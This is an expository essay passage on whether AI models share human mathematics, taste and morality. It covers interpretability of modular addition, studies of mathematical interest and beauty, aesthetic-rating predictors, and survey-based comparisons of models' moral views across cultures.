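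Base ten affects how models arrange numbers, but models also represent properties that have little to do with base ten. For example, you can't tell from a number's last decimal digit whether it is divisible by 7. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 performed at or near chance in GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, but reached a kappa of 84.4 percent in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Probes for the remainder after division by 3 performed at chance in GPT-2 and almost perfectly in Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues compared only eight models here, which differed in age and training as well as size. If the trend is real, more capable models represent more of the structure that numbers have in every base, while keeping the decimal pattern.

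### Sums on a circle

By contrast, some networks learn arithmetic without any human prose. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like a clock, so 9 plus 7 is 4 on a twelve-hour clock. Minsky considered this kind of counting in cycles useless for keeping track of real things.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out how they calculated the answers. The networks first memorised examples and then, after much more training, suddenly began to answer new sums correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The change inside the networks was gradual, because a general method grew stronger while the memorised answers were still interfering with it.

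The general method turns each number into a rotation. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. They add up to 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and cannot wrap around.

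The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

For 9 and 7 this gives $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times (-0.5) = -0.5$, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the size used in the best-known experiments, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result.

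Several rotations at different speeds solve this problem. Suppose a second rotation moves 150 degrees per hour instead of 30. The answer 5 now scores 0.87 on the first rotation and −0.87 on the second, for a total of 0. The correct answer scores 1 on both, for a total of 2, and the next-highest answers, 2 and 6, each total 1.

For some years it was unclear how much of this method every network would find. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations and found that networks used solutions from one family, but which ones they used varied arbitrarily. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock" and discovered a different one, the "pizza". Some networks used both at once. Other researchers found that networks combining permutations (reorderings of a list) did not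 use the generalised rotation method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the idea of a universal method seemed untenable by this point.

Later work has partly restored the case for universality, at least for modular addition. One paper argues that the various methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) studied 100 networks at each of several depths and concluded that they tend to reach a common arrangement of output scores. It also shows that the flat discs characteristic of the pizza method are projections of the torus (a doughnut shape) that other networks use, so the two methods are more closely related than they looked.

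An apparent difference can also come from the way researchers analyse a network. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method than those that learned modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' use of a form of Fourier analysis designed for addition. With the form suited to multiplication, the pattern is simple, because the network turns multiplication into addition using a kind of logarithm. For example, every nonzero remainder after division by 7 is the remainder of some power of 3. Since $3^4$ leaves remainder 4 and $3^5$ leaves remainder 5, we can multiply 4 and 5 by adding the exponents to get $3^9$, which leaves remainder 6. Direct multiplication gives 20, which also leaves remainder 6.

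Periodic features also appear with different kinds of input and different training methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in a network that did modular addition with images. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) used a different training algorithm and obtained wave-shaped weights.

The speeds of the rotations can vary between networks because no speed suits the task better than another. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 5 and taking remainders shuffles the numbers but keeps every sum correct, and this shuffle also turns one speed into another. Round decimal numbers are more common in a language model's corpus, however, which makes certain periods more useful than others. This suggests that the agreement of language models on periods of 2, 5 and 10 is the human part of their arithmetic,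 whereas rotation suits modular addition itself.

But people chose the task, and a task about cycles was likely to favour circles. Fu and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. These networks reached no common representation, and the result varied with the training algorithm and the random starting point. A true statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 can therefore be the same for every learner even if they represent the numbers differently.

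### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

A model that has learned only decimal arithmetic should struggle when the base changes. In base seven, 66 plus 50 is 146, because the two numbers are 48 and 35 in decimal and their sum is 83, or $1 \times 49 + 4 \times 7 + 6$. Someone who adds them as decimal numbers will answer 116.

Older results suggest that models soon learned to handle changes of base. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on puzzles in several bases, written first with familiar letters and then with arbitrary symbols. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle in both versions, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed some. The study also used Linguistics Olympiad puzzles about real number systems, including Ndom, which counts in sixes, and Umbu-Ungu, which counts in 24s. Results on these varied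 considerably between languages. The difficulty may lie more in working out an unfamiliar system from a few examples than in calculating with it.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The test included addition and multiplication of one- to ten-digit numbers in bases 7 and 10, with 50 problems of each type and 32 attempts at each. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy on these problems could differ greatly in how many they solved at least once.

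A single accuracy score can hide whether a model has the concept of a base. Suppose two models each get half of their base-seven sums right on the first attempt. One solves the same half every time, while the other has an even chance on each sum. After 32 attempts at each sum, the first has still solved only half, but the second has almost certainly solved all of them. The second model has a general method and sometimes makes mistakes, perhaps by working in decimal, whereas the first may have no method for the harder sums.

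Researchers show the same habit in their vocabulary. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test set that pairs each "factual" sum in base ten with a "counterfactual" one in another base, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base eight. The base-eight sum is less familiar than one in base ten but equally true.

### Which problems are worth solving?

A model that calculates correctly in any base may still have inherited its sense of which calculations matter. By 2026, models were contributing to research mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, but notes that such systems still pursue goals stated in an existing conceptual framework. In this case, Erdős had chosen the question long before.

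In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared how 12 language models and people judge competition problems. They asked 63 people recruited online to rate ten problems each, from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. Most of the 18 problems came from American school competitions or were variants of competition problems. One was a deliberately dull control, "What is 28 + 13?"

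The models' average ratings agreed well with people's. The squared correlation, the share of variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Two halves of the human group agreed at 0.72, so the best models matched the human average about as well as people did. The dull control may have made agreement easier, since almost anyone would rate it low.

The models did less well at reproducing the variety of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the spread of people's ratings for a problem. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The small model Mistral 7B was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and GPT-5 was 21.2. A mixture of four models was 9.07 points away, closer than any one of them alone.

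Models' interest ratings also followed their difficulty ratings much more closely than people's did. The squared correlation between the two averaged 0.47 within individual people and was at least about 0.9 in the reasoning models. People often found a hard problem tedious or an easy one charming, which the reasoning models rarely did.

Forty-eight competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important various reasons, such as a simple and elegant statement, were for finding a problem interesting. Their ratings for every reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models chose only one or two of the available ratings for each reason, even when sampled 50 times. These models had apparently learned a typical view of what makes a problem interesting, but not how much people disagree about it.

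Three of the models wrote new problems. After the researchers removed the invalid ones, a further group of people gave the rest average ratings of about 59 to 63. Even the model whose judgments came closest to people's had a correlation of only 0.336 with these ratings, which was not statistically significant. A universal sense of interest should carry over from human-written problems to new ones, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the models have one, although the problems were few.

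### Shared and subjective interest

Gangloff studied what mathematicians chose to single out, instead of asking for ratings. The main source was Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators include some in lists of important theorems, and the community gives some of them names. Gangloff treated each of these three practices as an evaluator with its own taste, and described every theorem by features such as the length of its statement and proof and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it. An evaluator's taste is then a set of weights $w_c$ on these features, which divides into a shared part and a subjective part:

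$$w_c = w_0 + \delta_c$$

Gangloff scored each set of weights by the probability that it ranks a theorem the evaluator singled out above one the evaluator did not. Guessing gives 0.5. For main results, the full weights scored 0.783 and the shared part alone 0.758. The shared part therefore kept $0.258/0.283$, or 91 percent, of the improvement over guessing. It kept 99 percent for the lists and 98 percent for named theorems.

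These percentages are shares of what the chosen features can predict, which is well short of everything that makes a theorem interesting. The features are much better for identifying an important result than for finding the best way to state it. Gangloff tested whether they could distinguish real theorems from close variants, such as special cases or weaker versions. With clues from the surrounding text excluded, they identified the real theorem only 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for random choice.

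The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several areas. Separate weights for each area predicted no better than the shared ones, although Gangloff had expected mathematicians in different areas, such as algebraists and probabilists, to value different things. Individual authors did have small, stable preferences.

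Some of this taste carried over to two other libraries, built by different communities with different conventions. Weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems in the Metamath library were on a well-known list of 100 almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (0.769 compared with 0.778). The Mathlib weights failed for theorems whose names do not come from a person. In Metamath these are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law $a + b = b + a$, which the weights ranked below other theorems. People name these laws because they use them constantly, even if they don't find them deep.

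A language model acting as judge did about as well as the features when it could see the proof, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the theorems that people teach and celebrate. The model does not seem to rely on remembering particular papers, because it did better on papers posted after its release than on older ones. A model could do this because it had absorbed mathematicians' taste, or because it recognised, independently of people, when a theorem is deep.

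Gangloff acknowledges that agreement between mathematicians who share an education and a canon shows only that their taste is intersubjective, meaning that they share it. Testing other libraries and later periods strengthens the case for an objective standard, but every available evaluator is still either a human mathematician working today or a model trained on human writing.

### Do people agree about beautiful proofs?

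Beauty is different from interest, and the evidence about it is more complicated. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Whether mathematicians called a proof beautiful was almost unrelated to whether they called it simple, although many mathematicians say that beauty lies in simplicity. Asking models about their taste could therefore mislead researchers, because a model trained on essays about mathematics could repeat the connection between beauty and simplicity even if mathematicians do not use it when they judge actual proofs.

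In a later study, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate the qualities of the same proof and found that they disagreed widely. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) found more agreement in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, where participants chose the more beautiful item from each pair. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British students gave broadly similar rankings. People may agree about which of two proofs is more beautiful even if they describe each one differently. But British and Chinese mathematicians now learn much the same mathematics, so their agreement might come from their training.

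In *Intuitions about mathematical beauty* (2019), Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked people without professional mathematical training to judge how similar short mathematical arguments were to landscape paintings and, in another experiment, to pieces of piano music. Participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict. This suggests that laypeople share some of their responses to mathematical arguments, which professional training cannot explain. It doesn't show that these responses are universal, because people who share a culture might connect ideas with paintings in similar ways.

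### Platonism and embodied mathematics

Platonists hold that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of anyone who thinks about them. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argue instead that people build mathematics from bodily experience through metaphor. We understand addition as putting collections of objects together or as taking steps along a path, and infinity by imagining that an endless process has a final result. On their view, we can know only the mathematics that human brains make possible.

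Both views can account for the decimal peaks. Lakoff and Núñez can point out that people have ten fingers, and a Platonist can reply that base ten is a way of writing numbers, not a property of the numbers themselves.

The networks that learned modular addition seem to support Platonism. They had never handled objects or walked along a path, yet they learned a structure that mathematicians had described long before. A defender of embodied mathematics might answer that nothing in the network rotates, and that "rotation" is the researchers' metaphor for a pattern of multiplications. The word is a metaphor, but the formulas predict the network's answers whatever metaphor is used to explain them.

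A better reply is that a pocket calculator also adds without a body. Lakoff and Núñez want to explain how people understand addition, and a device that produces correct sums may not understand anything. The networks are evidence against the stronger claim that only creatures with bodies like ours could find the structure of arithmetic, but the theory of embodied mathematics can be true even if that claim is false.

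Language models are a particularly poor test of this dispute because their training text is full of the metaphors in question. People write that prices rise, that one number is close to another and that a series goes on forever. A model without a body could reproduce the reasoning that goes with these expressions because it learned from writers who had bodies.

Perfect agreement between all learners would not prove Platonism. Formalists, who regard mathematics as manipulating symbols according to rules, also expect everyone who adopts the same rules to get the same sums. Experiments on learners can therefore support the claim that a mathematical concept is universal, but not that it exists apart from minds.

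Platonists can also disagree about taste. Some might say that mathematicians agree because they respond to the real depth of a theorem, and others that the theorem exists but only people find it interesting. On an embodied account, the agreement comes from similar brains and similar training. Gangloff's shared weights are compatible with all of these views, but another kind of learner could value some of the features and not others. Any mathematician with limited time has a reason to value a short statement that saves a long proof, whatever its body is like. A preference for proofs that can be seen at a glance in a diagram is more likely to depend on having human eyes.

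## Whose sense of beauty does a model have?

People perceive pictures, songs and faces through their senses, so the human body may matter more to beauty than to mathematics. AI systems differ in how they arrive at a judgment of beauty. Some learn from people's ratings to predict the score a new picture would get. Other networks learn only to recognise or compare images, and researchers check afterwards whether the networks' representations contain information about beauty. Chatbots give an opinion when asked, drawing on what they have learned from text, images and post-training.

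### A predictor trained on ratings

Developers of image generators have to choose among billions of pictures from the web, and many let a model do it. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built one widely used model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how he made it and tests which pictures get high scores.

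A CLIP model first turns the picture $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$. The predictor's layers are linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that embedding:

$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores are close to people's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. To filter a collection, a developer scores every picture and discards those below a threshold. Of LAION's 5.86 billion captioned images, about 1.2 billion with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the filtered collection, so the predictor also influenced what the generator learned to draw.

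The ratings came from three collections:

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

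Schuhmann included each collection once, so one enthusiast's rating of an AI-generated image could count as much as the average of 200 contest votes. According to the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, its raters were largely WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and their preferences are not universal.

In the contests, members voted on how well a photograph fitted a theme, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on these scores may therefore treat a frightening picture as less beautiful. Averaging the votes also removes disagreement, which was greatest for unconventional photographs.

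Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. Some of the museum's departments compare as follows:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
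| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes, though they accept that the scores may also favour flat pictures over objects. The table suggests that this second factor is important, because Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, has the lowest median, and European sculpture scores about the same as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania. But a preference for flat, realistic pictures is also a cultural bias, because it disadvantages any tradition that excels at carving or pattern.

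The preference for realism also appears in the scores for individual painters. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

The source of this preference for realism is harder to identify. Taylor and colleagues emphasise Schuhmann, who chose the predictor's design by judging its results by his own taste. But about 60 percent of the training images were contest photographs with other people's votes, and this data alone could produce the preference. Either way, the predictor inherited its taste from a group much narrower than a whole culture.

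### Beauty in networks that never saw a rating

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, asked how much information about beauty a vision model picks up without being trained on ratings. They surveyed 180 networks, most of which had learned only visual tasks such as naming objects. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula to predict people's average rating of a picture from the layer's representation, then tested it on pictures they had left out. The pictures came from two sets, OASIS, which contained 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, and Vessel, which also included art and architecture.

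No formula can predict an average better than the average predicts itself. To estimate this limit, the researchers repeatedly split the raters in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings, with a correction for the smaller groups. They then divided the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings by the square of this reliability:

$$\text{explainable variance explained} = \frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

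For beauty, the 72 networks trained to recognise objects gave these average results:

| | OASIS | Vessel set |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average rating | 0.746 | 0.671 |
| Reliability of the average rating | 0.989 | 0.862 |
| Explainable variance explained | 57% | 61% |

The best network trained on images alone reached 73 percent, averaged over ratings of beauty, pleasantness and excitement. The best CLIP model reached 87 percent.

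Agreement between individuals sets a second, much lower ceiling. In the Vessel set, one person's beauty ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.461. The typical network, at 0.671, was closer to the group's average than any single rater was. An average cancels out personal preferences, and the researchers fitted their formula to that average, which helps explain the difference. When they fitted it to one person at a time on OASIS, the correlation for beauty fell to 0.43 on average and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67. The networks therefore contain much more information about typical taste than about any particular person's.

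Prediction accuracy also varied with the kind of image. In the Vessel set, the correlation was 0.884 for faces and 0.451 for art, and people agreed least about art.

Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* describes a related study, led by Kiyohito Iigaya, that predicted how much people liked paintings. The researchers combined simple features, such as colour, with more complex ones, such as how abstract a painting is. A program trained on preferences for art could also predict which photographs volunteers would like. A follow-up, *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, reports that the same features appear in a network first trained to recognise objects. The simple features were easier to read from early layers, and the complex ones from deeper layers. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the method did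 not explain what is unique to each person's taste. He suggested this may come from a painting's meaning or from the person's past experiences.

### General perception or photographers' habits?

Several of Conwell and colleagues' results suggest that perceptual learning produces the features that predict ratings. Networks with random parameters always predicted ratings worse than their trained counterparts. Networks trained on images without category labels did as well as those trained with labels, so human labels aren't necessary. The deepest layers were the most useful, which means brightness or colour alone can't explain the result.

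But the standard of beauty came from the raters, since the networks supplied only the features. If another society preferred the pictures these raters disliked, reversing the signs in the formula would predict that society's taste equally well from the same network. The result shows that the differences people respond to are easy to find in the representation, but not that the network favours one side of them.

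The researchers also did not find one formula for beauty in general. A formula fitted to landscapes in one set predicted ratings of landscapes in the other fairly well, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.47. The predictions of a formula fitted to faces had a correlation of only 0.055 with the ratings in OASIS.

The training images raise the same problem as the Wikipedia photographs that Huh and colleagues used, because people chose what to show in them. A network trained on millions of such pictures could learn what photographers look for as well as how the world looks. Researchers could separate the two by training a second network on pictures taken automatically at random times and in random directions. If its features predicted beauty equally well, photographers' choices would not be the explanation.

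Language may add some information. CLIP learned from captions, some of which probably called a sunset beautiful, but it also learned from far more images than the networks trained to recognise objects. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images, training on captions alone made little difference, but combining them with visual training helped the largest network considerably. An earlier paper, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024), also found that vision alone accounts for most of the explainable variance.

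Rusnak (2025) makes the boldest case for a universal basis in *Representing Beauty*. For each picture, Rusnak compared which others DINOv2 and several other vision models represented as most similar, the same kind of test that Huh and colleagues used. The models agreed more about photographs with high beauty ratings than about those with low ones. This also held for a CLIP model trained almost entirely on Chinese data, and when Rusnak added a collection of mainly Asian art rated by Chinese people. Rusnak infers that beauty has an objective basis in physical form, although human perception and culture shape how we find it.

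A simpler explanation is that people tend to give high ratings to photographs with a sharp, well-lit subject, which should be easier for any two networks to sort. Rusnak kept only one picture for each predicted type of object, so that the beautiful set would not contain fewer subjects, but this doesn't make the two sets equally clear. Agreement about what a picture resembles doesn't show that the networks agree it is beautiful. Rusnak also mentions that people select attractive pictures before uploading them, which makes it difficult to rule out human habits as the cause.

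### Asking a model what it likes

Multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text, often rank things by beauty much as people do but give different scores. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study by the beauty-advice company QOVES, compared Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with 2,513 people who rated faces. The models put the faces in much the same order as people did, but gave higher scores within a narrower range. They may have learned the order from their training data and the higher scores from post-training, which often rewards politeness, but the study did not test this.

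Models can also agree with one another without any human ranking to copy directly. In *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models compared every pair of songs and every pair of music videos by the same group, for 14 K-pop girl groups. They chose the better one in each pair, in both orders and five times over, judging songs from the sound alone and videos from the pictures alone. Agreement between models, measured by Kendall's $W$ (where 1 means identical rankings), ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos.

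These ranges are not directly comparable, because $W$ depends on the number of models $m$. Six models with unrelated tastes would score about 1/6 on average, and 28 would score about 1/28. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is a fairer measure:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

This gives −0.04 to 0.31 for the six audio models and 0.45 to 0.76 for the 28 video models. The video models agree about videos much more than the audio models agree about songs, but the 28 video models are versions of a few model families, so their results are not independent. The video rankings also correlated with YouTube views, more strongly in some groups than in others, but views reflect fame and marketing as well as taste. Wang and colleagues did not compare the models with human raters.

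A ranking shows little about the reasons behind it. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared comments on 1,227 photographs by models, including GPT-5.5, with comments from an online photography forum. Every model's average score for similarity of substance was between 1.81 and 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 5. People were selective about what they discussed, while the models commented on nearly every aspect of a photograph and repeated themselves. Four language models acting as judges still preferred the leading models' comments to the human ones. If a developer used such judges to improve a model, its criticism could come to follow the standards of models rather than those of people.

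*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to discuss Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art, and scored their answers against experts' critiques. The models described what was visible better than they explained its symbolism, history or philosophy. Thirteen of the 15 scored higher on Western works than on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, itself one of the 15 models, judged the answers, and the researchers calibrated its scores against those of human experts, who agreed only moderately with one another. The scores measure how well a model discusses a tradition's art, not how much the model likes that art.

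A model's taste can also be closer to that of some groups within a society than others. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the default judgments of 19 multimodal models with those of groups of people by gender, age and education. Seventeen were closest to women's preferences, and in the rating task nearly all were closest to female raters aged 22 to 25 with a university education. Taylor and colleagues had found that LAION's predictor favoured images whose captions mention women, which they attributed to a male point of view. The two findings are compatible, since Taylor and colleagues looked at who is in the picture, while *AesBiasBench* looked at whose judgments the models match. Together they are a reason not to speak of a single "AI taste".

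Researchers could test cultural inheritance more directly by having people in several societies rank the same works and then checking whose ranking each model reproduces. The works should include some on which the societies are known to disagree, such as dissonant chords, since Tsimane' listeners don't share the Western dislike of them.

### Beauty learned from description

A model trained only on text learns about paintings and music without images or sound. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured what such a model can learn from language about human experience. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on the scales that people had used in two large surveys. Some scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how much people experience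 it through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body.

The researchers then asked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Training included images | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
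| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision, and Gemini and PaLM showed a weaker version of this pattern. Images probably helped, but the newer models may also have differed in ways their developers did not disclose. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found a similar gap in four OpenAI models. The larger models came closer to human ratings, but all four differed from people more than people differed from one another. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies.

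GPT-3.5 rated whether things are good or bad much as people do, with a correlation of 0.90. Text alone can therefore teach a model that people like roses and sunsets, and which paintings critics admire. It teaches the model much less about the experience those judgments refer to.

A text-only model's sense of beauty should be most reliable for things that people have often praised in writing. To judge an unfamiliar sculpture from a detailed description, the model would have to rely on similar descriptions, and it would lack whatever the writer left out. It would also inherit judgments without the perceptions that might correct them, whereas a person who has read that dissonance is ugly can listen to it and disagree.

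### Hume, Kant and the pleasure of easy seeing

The paper on faces opens with David Hume's remark that beauty exists only in the mind. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume presents this as a common view but argues that some judges are better than others. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who perceive fine differences, have practice, compare many works and put aside prejudice. If Hume is right, a model trained on centuries of criticism should agree more with experienced critics than with casual raters. LAION's predictor was unlikely to learn such a standard, because many of its training images had only one vote, from an enthusiast.

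Hume's example of a good judge comes from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine, and one notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. A text-only model could learn every published opinion about a wine, but it could not taste the leather or iron in it.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), held that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree, although no rule can prove that it is beautiful. The person bases this demand on the pleasure they feel when imagination and understanding work freely together, and on the assumption that other people have the same mental powers. For Kant, predicting ratings perfectly with a formula would not count as judging beauty, because the formula's output only describes what others like. His theory therefore doesn't predict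 how well a model will match human ratings. Kant also limited beauty to beings that are both animal and rational, so the agreement he had in mind is among humans and need not extend to machines.

On evolutionary accounts, people find some things beautiful because the preference helped their ancestors survive or reproduce, for example by leading them to fertile land or healthy partners. These accounts predict that people will agree more about landscapes and faces than about art, and that models will inherit these preferences from human data. Conwell and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* reports that simple properties of a picture can predict both how infants look at art and which art adults like. Infants have had little time to learn a culture's taste, although they have already spent months looking at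 the world. There is no reason to expect a learner without our evolutionary history to share such preferences unless it learned them from us.

Fluency accounts trace the pleasure to ease of processing instead. *Less is more* (2025) used activity in an artificial network as a proxy for the energy a visual system would use on each of 4,914 images, and found that human observers preferred images that took less energy to process. Any learner with limited resources benefits from easier processing, so this might be a universal basis for taste. But low activity in a network is not pleasure, and the account has difficulty explaining why some art experts prefer asymmetry or why a blank wall can be boring.

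Fluency also depends on experience. A network trained on Japanese prints should process a new Japanese print more easily than a network trained on oil portraits would. Experience could also explain why the Hadza preferred average Hadza faces but not average European ones. If fluency is the source of beauty, learners with different experience could disagree about almost every picture even though they share the same mechanism.

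## Whose morality does a model express?

Researchers can use decades of survey data to compare a model's moral views with people's. Since 1981, the World Values Survey (WVS) has asked nationally representative samples in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics, and right and wrong. The standard method is to ask a model the same questions and see which countries' answers are closest to its own. If its answers are much closer to those of some societies than others, the model has probably inherited culture-specific judgments.

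### One question and two countries

Suppose the survey asks how important religion is in a person's life, and two countries answer as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very important | 60% | 10% |
| 2. Rather important | 25% | 20% |
| 3. Not very important | 10% | 35% |
| 4. Not at all important | 5% | 35% |

A model answers "not very important" every time. People's answers are on average 1.5 steps away from the model's in country A and 0.75 steps away in country B. Dividing by 3, the largest possible number of steps, gives distances of 0.50 and 0.25, so the model's answers are closer to those of country B.

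Researchers call this measure the normalised Wasserstein distance. It also works when the model's answers vary. For a question with $K$ ordered answers,

$$d(M,H) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_M(k) - F_H(k)\right|$$

where $F_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answers that are at or before answer $k$ on the list, and $F_H(k)$ is the same share for people.

Now suppose someone asks the model how a person from country A would answer, and it replies "rather important". The answer has moved one step out of three, or 0.33, and the distance to country A has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. The best single answer, "very important", would still leave a distance of 0.20, because 40 percent of people in country A would answer differently. In country B, the model's original answer is already the best single answer and almost equals the national average of 2.95, yet the distance is 0.25. A large distance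 can therefore mean that the model's typical answer is wrong for the country, that its answers vary too little, or both.

### A Western default

The first large comparisons appeared in 2023. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) combined questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center. According to the summary in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) found that the greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people resembled the model (a correlation of −0.70).

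Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five GPT models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes these models as closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries but did not remove the Western default.

Newer models still have this default. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as a "typical human". They placed its answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges societies on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. Its answers fell among the countries of Catholic Europe.

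The models were asked how a typical human would answer, and most people live in countries elsewhere on the map. So even if there are universal moral truths, the models' resemblance to these societies is unlikely to mean that they have learned that these societies are right about more questions.

The developer's country seems to matter less than one might expect. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared American, Polish and Chinese models with 63 demographic groups from the three countries. No model matched its home country best, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was furthest from Chinese respondents, at a distance of 0.436. It was also by far the smallest of the three, so it may have been worse at the task.

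### What a country's name changes

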